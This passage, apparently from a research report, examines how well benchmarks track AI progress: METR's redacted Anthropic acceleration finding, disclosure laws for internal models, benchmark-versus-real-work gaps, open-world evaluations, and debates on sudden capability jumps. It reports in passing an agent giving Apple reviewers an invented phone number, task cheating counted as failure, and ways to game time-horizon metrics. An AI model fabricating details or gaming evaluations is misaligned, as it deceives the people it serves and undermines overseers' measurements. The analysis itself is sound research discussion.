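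Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also argued that the information is commercially sensitive. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

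His argument is strongest for training methods, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for facts such as how much of the acceleration METR attributes to each cause, though even these might help a rival decide where to look. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had an obvious interest in keeping its secrets, and perhaps also in a report that it was improving twice as fast as before.

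METR has some independence from that interest. It takes no payment for this work, though Anthropic and other companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it has criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026, it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and badly framed questions (METR, 2026). Still, METR needs companies to give it access again, and nobody else has seen the evidence.

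### What happens if the best models stay inside?

Companies have strong reasons to release their models, since customers pay for them and rivals may soon offer something similar. But a model that speeds up research is valuable to its developer even if no customer uses it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in 2025 that companies could use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, including to speed up the next round of development, with very little outside scrutiny.

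METR's report makes this worry more than theoretical, at least for Anthropic. Brinsa argues that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an advance and its disclosure. If progress becomes twice as fast, a three-month delay in disclosure hides as much progress as a six-month delay did before.

Even with access to the same model, outsiders would have far less computing power to run it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, loosely estimates that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A company can set thousands of copies to work on a problem, so it may learn what a model can do at scale long before its customers can.

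Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi also quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend continues, Claude would be leading most of that research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This forecast assumes that the last tasks to be automated are no harder than the first.

Researchers who need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have to wait even longer. Studying a model's internal workings or retraining it without the developer's permission requires the weights, and the leading American companies do not release those of their best models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on its index. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro suggested a lag of eight months, at least on tests that DeepSeek had not chosen. If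 a closed model also spends three months inside its company before release, researchers working with open weights are studying abilities that the leading developer had six to eleven months earlier.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it directly addresses developers' internal use of their models. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those internal risks. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

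The public cannot see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests. Developers must publish a report on a model only when they deploy it, which the law defines as making it available to someone else. A company that keeps a model to itself can therefore comply with the law without telling the public that the model exists.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Since it was amended in early 2026, it closely resembles California's law. Developers must publish a framework, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive their reports. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law requires a company to report that its research has sped up, unless that is part of a risk assessment.

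In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, or after the developer knows that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a model well before the public does. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send its AI Office a detailed report on each such model, but the report is due around the time the model goes on the market. The AI Act generally excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that a company uses only internally.

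All of these rules depend heavily on what developers choose to assess and how they describe it. None of them gives an independent tester the access that Anthropic granted METR voluntarily and on its own terms. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the unredacted report. Legislators could then read the evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it, which would answer McCandlish's main objection as long as nobody leaked it.

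## Do benchmark gains match gains in real work?

If Congress published every benchmark score in METR's report, readers would know how well Anthropic's unreleased models do on tests, but not how much of the company's work those models can take over. Readers could infer that from the scores only if the tests resembled the work, and test designers have practical reasons to choose tasks that don't.

### Tasks that are cheap to grade

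An engineer investigating why a training run became unstable asks colleagues what they changed, works out which of several hundred logs matter, and decides when an explanation is good enough to act on. To turn this job into a benchmark task, a designer has to supply the right logs, plant one known cause and write a program that recognises it. Testers can then easily run the task a thousand times, but the designer has already done much of the hard part.

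Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmark design choices can make scores too high or too low. Scores can be too high because developers can train on any task that a program can grade, and some platforms for running benchmarks are also used for training. *How to game the METR plot* explains how this could affect time horizons. One of METR's main task collections has public descriptions, and the tasks of 1.5 to 3.5 hours are mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs. A developer could pay for similar exercises, train its model on them, and lengthen the model's horizon without making it better at other work of the same length.

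Benchmark scores can be too low because an agent may hit a CAPTCHA or a request limit that a person working with it could resolve in seconds. Cost also keeps benchmark tasks small. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. A benchmark of 200 such tasks would cost about $4 million per model.

Even tests of realistic work tend to end up with automated grading. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for experts to grade by hand. But the results people usually quote come from GDPval-AA, a version that a language model grades.

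### Do designers check what their tests measure?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and 42 colleagues review all 445 recent language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. They report that about half test something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only half come with reasons to think they measure what they should, and 38% reuse material from existing benchmarks or exams.

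Testing a language model with an exam written for people can give misleading results even if the model has never seen the questions. A law exam doesn't need to check whether candidates can follow a client's rambling account of a dispute, because nearly everyone who passes can do that too, but a language model that passes may not be able to.

Bean and colleagues also found that only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so some reported wins may be due to chance. Their counts weight every benchmark equally, including many that no company has cited in a launch announcement, so they describe researchers' habits better than they describe the few tests that shape public opinion. A test published without a justification may still be valid, but its users have to check for themselves.

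Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product jobs and three in policy. The academics generally thought public benchmarks were good enough for tracking progress in their field. People in product and policy jobs used scores mainly to compare models and rule some out. A low score could stop them from deploying a model, but a high score alone was not enough for them to deploy it, and several had written internal tests closer to their own work.

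The sample is small, and the interviews took place in September 2024, before most companies had agents that could work for hours. But the caution has some support from a study Hardy and colleagues cite, in which none of five AI tools in an American hospital met the expectations created by their measured accuracy.

### Ramez Naam's comparison

AI developers are in a better position than hospitals to measure the gap between benchmark gains and gains in real work, because their own staff use AI agents all day and the companies keep the records. Benchmarks of AI research are a poor substitute for those records. METR (2026) notes that most report no human baseline, or only a score that people reached in 8 or 40 hours, and that the benchmark problems often differ from those that the leading companies work on.

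OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how their staff use agents. On 21 November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared these figures with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. He converted a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon, which is possible because the two measures rise together. From the company's records, he estimated how long a task can be before its agents succeed less than 80% of the time. By these estimates, the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one in the company's records for OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google.

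He makes two further comparisons, one using an estimate for the best models available on 1 September and the other using AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025.

| Horizon that Naam compares with the companies' own | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the same model's index score | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Inferred from the best index score on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |
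| AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and by 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, the horizons in the first row are about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

The first row is the fairest comparison because it compares a model's test results with the same model's work. The second row may compare a company's agents with a better model that its staff did not have. The third row tests a forecast, which can be wrong even if every benchmark is sound.

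A ratio of 33 is only about five doublings, so with horizons doubling roughly every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the tests. If that delay stayed constant, we could still use METR's trend to measure how fast agents are improving at real work. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

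### What the companies' documents support

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

If we fit METR's curve to these rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges, the 80% horizon for October is about 16 minutes. This is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his figure for OpenAI is a fair reading of the data.

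The same calculation gives much less support to the claim that the gap is growing. The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Only the 80% horizon hardly changes, rising from 13 minutes to 16. It is less reliable than the 50% horizon because estimating it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

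The difference in level also looks smaller at 50% success. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, about five times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The true gap is probably larger, since OpenAI's staff had newer models by October.

The success rates may be inaccurate because of how they were measured. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. If most of those were failures, the published rates are too high. The classifier could also miss hidden faults. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

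Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* includes some categories that OpenAI's summary omits.

| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
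| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

With a spread this wide, the average depends heavily on which tasks researchers delegate. If they moved one task in five from the last row to the first, overall success would rise by 11 points without a change in the model. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as its models improved. This shift could exaggerate the gain if staff learned which tasks suit an agent, or hide part of it if they began to delegate harder ones.

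Google's safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research and found that some components of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. Both findings fit a short internal horizon, but neither establishes how long it is, so the ratio of 41 depends more on Naam's own analysis than the ratio of 33 does.

iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* relays Bloomberg reporting that some Google employees doubted that Argon's high test scores matched what it could do. They described its programming as uneven, with problems in building websites and apps. Others at Google believed the company had caught up with its rivals, so the article shows disagreement among staff more than a measured gap between scores and ability.

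### Three objections

Naam lists three objections to his comparison: the Epoch index may not be the right measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

The index makes the ratio imprecise. Under Ho and colleagues' fitted formula, an error of 0.2 units in a model's estimated capability doubles or halves its inferred horizon. But an error could produce a ratio of 33 by itself only if it were about 0.95 units, nearly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

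The conversion also goes beyond what METR can measure. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about 11 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds here, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 70 hours, and METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. Naam is therefore comparing real work with an extrapolation from tests, and the extrapolation may be wrong even if the tests are good. AI 2027 does not help, because that scenario is also an extrapolation.

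Anthropic being ahead can explain very little of the first row, which compares each company's agents with that company's own model. To account for a ratio of 33, Anthropic's agents would have to be about 20 months ahead in real work without a similar lead on the index. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data and says the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His demand for them is reasonable. Until Anthropic releases them, his result covers only two companies and excludes Anthropic, the one METR found to be accelerating.

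The objection about impossible tasks is much more damaging. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a mistake, or to use data it has no permission to open. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time.

The table shows how the horizons from OpenAI's figures change if we assume that some share of the tasks was impossible and fit the curve to the rest. The shares are invented, and each is the same for both task lengths and both months.

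| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 1.0 hours | 3.0 hours | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon more than doubles in seven months instead of growing by about a quarter. The apparent stagnation could come largely from requests no agent could have met. The gap in level shrinks, but 6.6 hours is still nine times as long as 44 minutes.

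METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR timed people who knew the field but were new to the task. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, it will assign less time to the same job, and the agents' measured time horizon will be shorter.

Naam's data are therefore good evidence that agents finish much less real research work unaided than their test scores suggest. They are weak evidence for a precise ratio, and weaker evidence that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than test scores.

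An agent can also be useful without finishing work unaided. A researcher can check its work, correct its course and try again, and in OpenAI's September data researchers intervened like this at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power for three months, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. The researchers were answering hypothetical questions about a product their employer sells, but their answers suggest that the agents are useful for much more than 12-minute jobs.

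### Open-world evaluations

Company records cover real work, but outsiders can't inspect them. Kapoor and colleagues propose another approach, which they call open-world evaluation. Testers give an agent one long, realistic task, often with real websites and customers, and allow people to help with obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing. They then read the record of what the agent did instead of reducing it to a score.

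For their first such test, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks cover coding, but few cover the other steps this required, including signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review.

The agent succeeded, and the app became available to download. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it could not find some login details it had stored. It also gave Apple's reviewers an invented telephone number, which a test that checked only the final app would have missed. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and almost all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

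The result suggests that app stores may soon receive many automated submissions, and the researchers told Apple about it four weeks before they published. It is much weaker evidence of the agent's reliability, because one success in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true success rate.

Open-world evaluations are weakest at comparing models. If a second model failed at the same task, nobody could tell from single runs whether it was worse or unlucky. A rerun a year later would not be a fair comparison either, because Apple's process may have changed and the web may contain accounts of the first attempt. Human help also makes results harder to compare, since two teams may intervene at different points. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limitations and recommend open-world evaluations as a supplement to benchmarks, for finding out what an agent can do at its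 best.

Kapoor and some of the same researchers have also used human judges to test agents' ability to do research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how they gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed both of the agents' results and rejected them.

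The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that agents had written them and may have favoured their own approach. Still, a program would struggle to grade failures such as giving up on a good idea too early. The result was more favourable in METR's NanoGPT test, which a program does grade. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, though many were not very original, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

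### Was progress invisible in 2025?

In January 2025, many people worried that ordinary use made AI look weaker than it was. News reports said progress had hit a wall, and chatbots felt much as they had since GPT-4. Lovely (2025) replied in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that progress had not stalled but had "just become invisible to most people", because it lay in tasks that only experts attempt.

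His evidence came mostly from tests. In June 2023, the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions, and 15 months later OpenAI's o1 outscored human experts on them. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. In a METR study of machine-learning tasks, agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, and the best agents still beat over a third of the experts when both had eight. Many news sites did not mention OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3, which made large gains on several such tests.

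In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), a companion piece in his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely recalls predicting in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, a view he had since changed.

Later evidence supports his main point. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their index accelerated in April 2024, well before the articles about AI hitting a wall. The faulty tasks and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified make the 72% score less reliable, but they probably don't account for most of the 67-point rise.

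The claim that higher test scores would lead to faster scientific research has held up less well. Lovely expected expert-level AI to matter because it would speed up research, and his best evidence was a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which claimed that materials scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. MIT later said the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion, and TIME removed the reference from Lovely's essay. The essay's remaining evidence was mostly test results, along with a statement by Google's chief executive that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code.

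OpenAI's task records now provide some of the missing evidence, at least for AI research. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026, a change that someone using a chatbot to plan meals could not have noticed. But agents still failed at most of these tasks nearly two years after the essay, which shows how risky it was to infer the automation of research from test scores.

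News of AI's progress in expert work has also become much easier to find. In January 2026, Witkin complained that people had reposted METR's graph "to death", and quoted a Google DeepMind engineer who said it was many people's first introduction to the argument that AI will matter. By November, news sites in several languages were reporting how often OpenAI's agents finish a four-hour task. Most readers still can't check such claims against their own experience. People who judged AI by everyday use in 2025 would have missed real gains in expert work. Readers in 2026 will overestimate AI if they take a 16-hour time horizon to mean that it can do two days of office work unsupervised.

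## Can a large jump in capability go unnoticed?

In 2025, ordinary users missed gains that anyone who read the benchmark results could have seen. Even people who read everything might miss a jump worth several years of progress, depending on who they are and what they have access to.

The public sees products, launch announcements and news, so it misses a jump if somebody is already using the new model and none of these reveals the jump. Outside researchers can also run released models and compare published scores, so they miss a jump only if they have the model and its scores on their tests still fit the old trend. A developer has the model from the day training ends. It misses a jump if it releases the model, or starts using it to build the next one, before anyone on its staff realises what the model can do.

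People can also miss a jump by noticing a gain but underestimating its size. For example, a researcher might see a model do slightly better on every test and not realize that it is three years ahead. But if a company knows about a jump and keeps quiet, only outsiders have missed it.

### Researchers who stop at the record

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that a large advance can look small because researchers have little reason to keep improving a new method once it holds the record. He thinks they often publish when its score beats the previous best, then move on. The best ImageNet results had improved fairly smoothly for about seven years, although he could list only about ten advances that mattered.

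Suppose a method could eventually cut an error rate from 5% to 3%. Its inventors publish a result of 4.8%, another group reaches 4.6%, and so on. A chart of the best published results shows ten small steps over several years, although one discovery made them all possible.

Greenblatt's main example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network using their average and spread across each small batch of training images. He considers it a large advance because later networks would do much worse without it. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%, where an error means the correct label was not among the network's five best guesses. That is 120 fewer errors on 100,000 test images, a difference too small to rule out chance by the usual formula.

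*Batch Normalization* (2015) reports a much larger gain in training speed. The original network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach its best accuracy, 72.2%. Adding only batch normalisation cut this to 13.3 million. The technique also let the researchers raise the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, to five times its old value. The original network broke down completely at that rate. With the higher rate and several smaller changes, the new network reached the same accuracy in 2.1 million steps, which the paper describes as 14 times fewer.

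| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Record error | 4.94% | 4.82% |
| Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | 31.0 million | 2.1 million |
| Best accuracy of a single network | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| Error of a similar set of combined networks | 6.67% | 4.9% |

We can roughly convert the first two rows into years of progress. GoogLeNet, a leading system from 2014, had an error of 6.67%, and the record had fallen to 4.94% by February 2015. At that pace, a further 0.12 points is about a month's progress at most. For training, an OpenAI estimate mentioned in a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky is that the computing power needed for a given ImageNet result halved in a little over a year. Fourteen times fewer steps is nearly four halvings, or more than four years of progress. This overstates the gain somewhat, because each step with batch normalisation takes a little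 more computing. Even so, the same advance looks about fifty times as large when measured by training steps as when measured by error.

The case supports Greenblatt's claim that a chart of records can hide a large advance, but it is weaker evidence for his explanation. The researchers combined six networks and adjusted several settings to beat the record, and the paper doesn't show that they could easily have gone much further. The improvement also looks small because the 4.94% record came from a rival group, which had improved its own system in other ways and published the result that same month. The error was more than a quarter lower than that of GoogLeNet, a more closely related system.

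Researchers noticed the advance. The paper's full title mentions faster training, so any researcher who read it knew about the gain, and only someone who followed the record alone would have missed it.

Greenblatt himself expects the argument to fail when beating the record by a wide margin is easy, as he thinks it was for ResNet, a later image-recognition design. The argument also applies less well to today's general-purpose models, because a company tests each model on dozens of benchmarks and can't stop improving it just as it reaches the record on each one. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gained 55 points over its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness, far more than a company needs to take the lead. A company well ahead of its rivals could still release a model only slightly better than theirs and keep a stronger one for itself, but the company would know about the jump.

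Greenblatt concludes that smooth progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to a future in which researchers have different incentives. One commenter on his post doubts that the incentives will change much, since many people will probably still be competing for tiny improvements just before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Another agrees that competition fills in the curve with small improvements but sees no reason this would prevent a jump later. These views are compatible, because competition for records may continue and somebody may still find a method so good that even a careless first attempt beats the record by a wide margin.

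### Other reasons for a smooth curve

In *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, Greenblatt considers explanations that don't depend on anyone stopping early. Different people may improve many parts of a system at once, as engineers do with an aircraft, so a slow year for one part coincides with a fast year for another. He finds this more plausible for the hardware and software used in training than for the models, which have fairly uniform designs. Progress might also follow the knowledge of the people in a field, which probably grows steadily. Or smooth progress may have an unknown common cause, since it occurs in a surprising number of fields.

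He also suggests that a field may make many small discoveries. If it makes n independent discoveries of equal size in an average year, its yearly progress typically varies by about 1/√n of the average. With four discoveries a year, the variation is 50%, and with 100 it is 10%. A commenter on the post finds this the most convincing explanation and adds that researchers tend to make the big discoveries early, partly because there are more ways to stumble on them.

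If progress consists of many small improvements, a smooth chart is accurate and there is no jump to miss. If researchers stop improving a method once it beats the record, the chart doesn't show how far the method could go, and even its inventors may not know. But the calculation can't be used to estimate how likely a large discovery is, because it assumes that every discovery is small. Greenblatt also points out that smooth progress need not be slow. It could be steady for years, speed up enormously, and then be steady again at the new rate.

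### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what comes before a breakthrough

One of the main disagreements between AI safety researchers Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is whether sudden gains happen at the front of a well-funded field. They debated it in an online chat in September 2021, and MIRI (2021), the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript that November.

Christiano expects AI to become more useful in small steps. If an extremely powerful system would be very valuable, so would the slightly worse one that someone could build six months earlier, so companies have a reason to build each version as soon as they can. He expects large jumps mainly where few people have been working. His example is AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players after a large laboratory, Google's DeepMind, took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on.

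Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that only starts working after somebody tells its builders about an idea like batch normalisation. Christiano thinks that will happen all the time to individual projects, but not to the best ones, because their builders will have already used the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky replies that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have almost none of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, but they can't travel even a tenth of the way to the Moon. No version of Bitcoin with most of its ideas came out a year earlier and handled a tenth of the transactions. He also thinks important inventions often start as prototypes at the edge of a large field, with little funding. The Wright brothers' aircraft was a tiny part of all spending on transport, so an observer tracking the total would have learned very little about it.

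Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on more than their examples suggest. In the later discussion with Ajeya Cotra, both accept that an AI able to improve itself explosively in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano thinks the slower system would appear years earlier, while Yudkowsky doesn't think the gap has to be that long. An outside observer would have plenty of warning if Christiano is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, the warning might be shorter than the time a company takes to release a model.

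Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* separates two events that people often confuse: a jump from mostly unimportant systems to AGI, and explosive progress after AGI exists. Smooth benchmark scores today provide some evidence against the first but little about the second, which depends on how well AI can improve AI.

They also disagree about whether anyone could measure the gap. When Christiano proposes comparing the rate of progress from one year to the next, Yudkowsky asks, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggests measuring how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how much output quality improves for a fixed amount of money. The first measure works well for batch normalisation, but Christiano concedes that combining many tasks into a measure people care about may be the hard part. Epoch AI later tried to solve this problem with its index.

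The record since 2021 fits Christiano's expectations fairly well. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily apart from a change in slope in 2024, though scores on some individual tests have risen sharply within months. But this barely counts against Yudkowsky, who was mainly predicting what happens once a system can improve itself or generalise as widely as people do. He said he would not be very surprised by ten years of useful AI without such a system. As Christiano pointed out, Yudkowsky could not win a bet on this view until the end of the world. Past surprises can't support his view much either, unless someone specifies in advance which surprises would count.

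### Counting a jump in years

One way to make the dispute more concrete is to count how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) extends the past trend, then expresses a sudden improvement in years of earlier progress:

size of jump in years = improvement / average yearly improvement before it

The project, which studies the future of AI, found that jumps equal to more than ten years of earlier progress are rare on measures people naturally care about. It had verified about five, in fields that included nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors and rocket-powered cars. It also gives a smaller example from chess, where the rating of the best programs rose in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of earlier progress.

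The count involves a fair amount of judgement about which measure to use and which part of the past to extend. For example, a nuclear bomb was a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts does not find an obvious jump in destruction per dollar. The project also leaves out the first appearance of anything new, because any rise from zero would count as an infinitely large jump. That is sensible for scooters or roller coasters, but a new kind of mental ability might also appear this way, and the low historical rate is weak evidence about that case.

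Christiano's attempt to measure the jump in Go shows how much such counts can vary. Programs had been improving by about one stone, the game's unit of handicap, per year since 1980. He estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, so it was nearly on trend. A successor that he calls AlphaZero gained about eight more stones, and he put it five or six years ahead of trend.

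He then repeated the calculation with Elo points, which are based on game results. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He reduced this to between seven and nine years to account for better hardware and for ratings that came partly from the program playing itself. His final guess was ten years.

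Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched afterwards for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. This is a good answer to the charge of hindsight, but his estimates still ranged from 5 to 11 years, even though Go has clear winners and an established rating system. The range would probably be wider for a model with hundreds of abilities.

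A claimed jump can also be impossible to measure because nobody tested the earlier system in the same way. In a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero as strong evidence against Christiano's view. This program reportedly learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames. But Yudkowsky had trouble finding out how many frames MuZero, an earlier program, would have needed to play as well.

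The size of a jump also seems to have little to do with how much attention it gets. Yudkowsky remembered the first AlphaGo as a greater shock than its successor, although by Christiano's count the successor made the larger jump. Christiano later thought he had understated how far ahead AlphaGo already was when it beat the champion Lee Sedol, so the two jumps may differ less than he estimated. In chess, Yudkowsky could not recall anyone saying that progress was rising above the trend. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it is plausible that few people noticed, because chess programs could already beat the best players in 2007 and an even stronger one changed very little for anyone else.

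### When steady gains cross a threshold

AlphaGo attracted attention because it beat people. A rating can rise by the same amount every year while the results of games against a fixed opponent change very quickly. Under the Elo system,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400))

The table shows an imaginary program that gains 200 points a year, the rate Christiano gives for earlier Go programs, and plays a champion whose strength stays the same.

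| Year | Program's rating minus champion's | Chance of winning a game | Chance of winning a five-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −600 | 3% | under 1% |
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 91% |
| 5 | 400 | 91% | 99% |

In two years, the program goes from probably losing a match to probably winning it, with no jump in ability. The mathematics is the same as when a metric creates a jump, but here the sudden change is real for anyone who cares about winning. Observers can predict the year of the upset if they follow the rating, but will have almost no warning if they wait for a program to win a match.

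For ordinary work, the change should usually be more gradual. AI Impacts argues that people vary in skill and that a machine will overtake them on different tasks at different times. If the crossing points for the tasks in an office are spread evenly over ten years, AI takes over about a tenth of them each year. People can also use a machine for only the parts it does well. But if a customer has to choose one supplier for the whole job, or if a machine can't start work until it is safe in every situation, the machine's weakest skill determines when it takes over, and the change may come all at once.

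AI Impacts also makes an economic argument against sudden gains in value. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who knew this would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, and value for money would barely rise. The argument depends on people knowing about the threshold in advance. If nobody knows how capable a model must be before it can, say, run a research project alone, companies can't aim their spending at that level, and they may pass it by accident.

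Yudkowsky considers the most important threshold to be the point at which AI can keep improving itself. He compares it to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. With a multiplication factor of 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. The small difference between the factors gives little indication of how much the outcomes will differ.

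AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely dominate the world, so we need a specific reason to expect this one to. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is evidence that AI can speed up its own development to some extent while people still do much of the work. This is closer to Christiano's view, in which systems that are moderately good at improving AI come first. But we can't tell from it whether a threshold lies ahead, or how near it is.

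### Abilities that nobody tests

A new method can also change models' abilities without much effect on existing scores. Yudkowsky asks whether the transformer, the design behind modern language models, caused a jump in the graphs. Christiano says he doesn't think so, and that transformers came before people had started testing models on the tasks where transformers help most. Yudkowsky says a dangerous new system could start the same way, with no great improvement on familiar tasks but much faster progress on something few people were measuring.

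ImageNet has a smaller example of this. A commenter under Greenblatt's first post argues that the top scores had stopped meaning much, partly because some of the labels were wrong. The commenter was more impressed by Florence, a model that reportedly had the right label among its five best guesses 97% of the time without being trained on the benchmark's examples. A score of 97% did not stand out on a chart of records, and the chart did not show that Florence had reached it without that training.

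AI Impacts doubts that an important new ability could stay invisible for long, because it would also improve something people already measure, such as how much profit a company makes from its resources. This is a good argument about the long run, but companies may take years to adopt a new technology, and Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep even powerful AI from having much effect on economic statistics. Broad economic measures may therefore not confirm that an ability was important until long after the first model had it.

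Researchers can notice a jump in capability sooner by trying models on unfamiliar tasks and examining what the models do, as open-world evaluations attempt, but they still have to think of the tasks.

### What could each observer miss?

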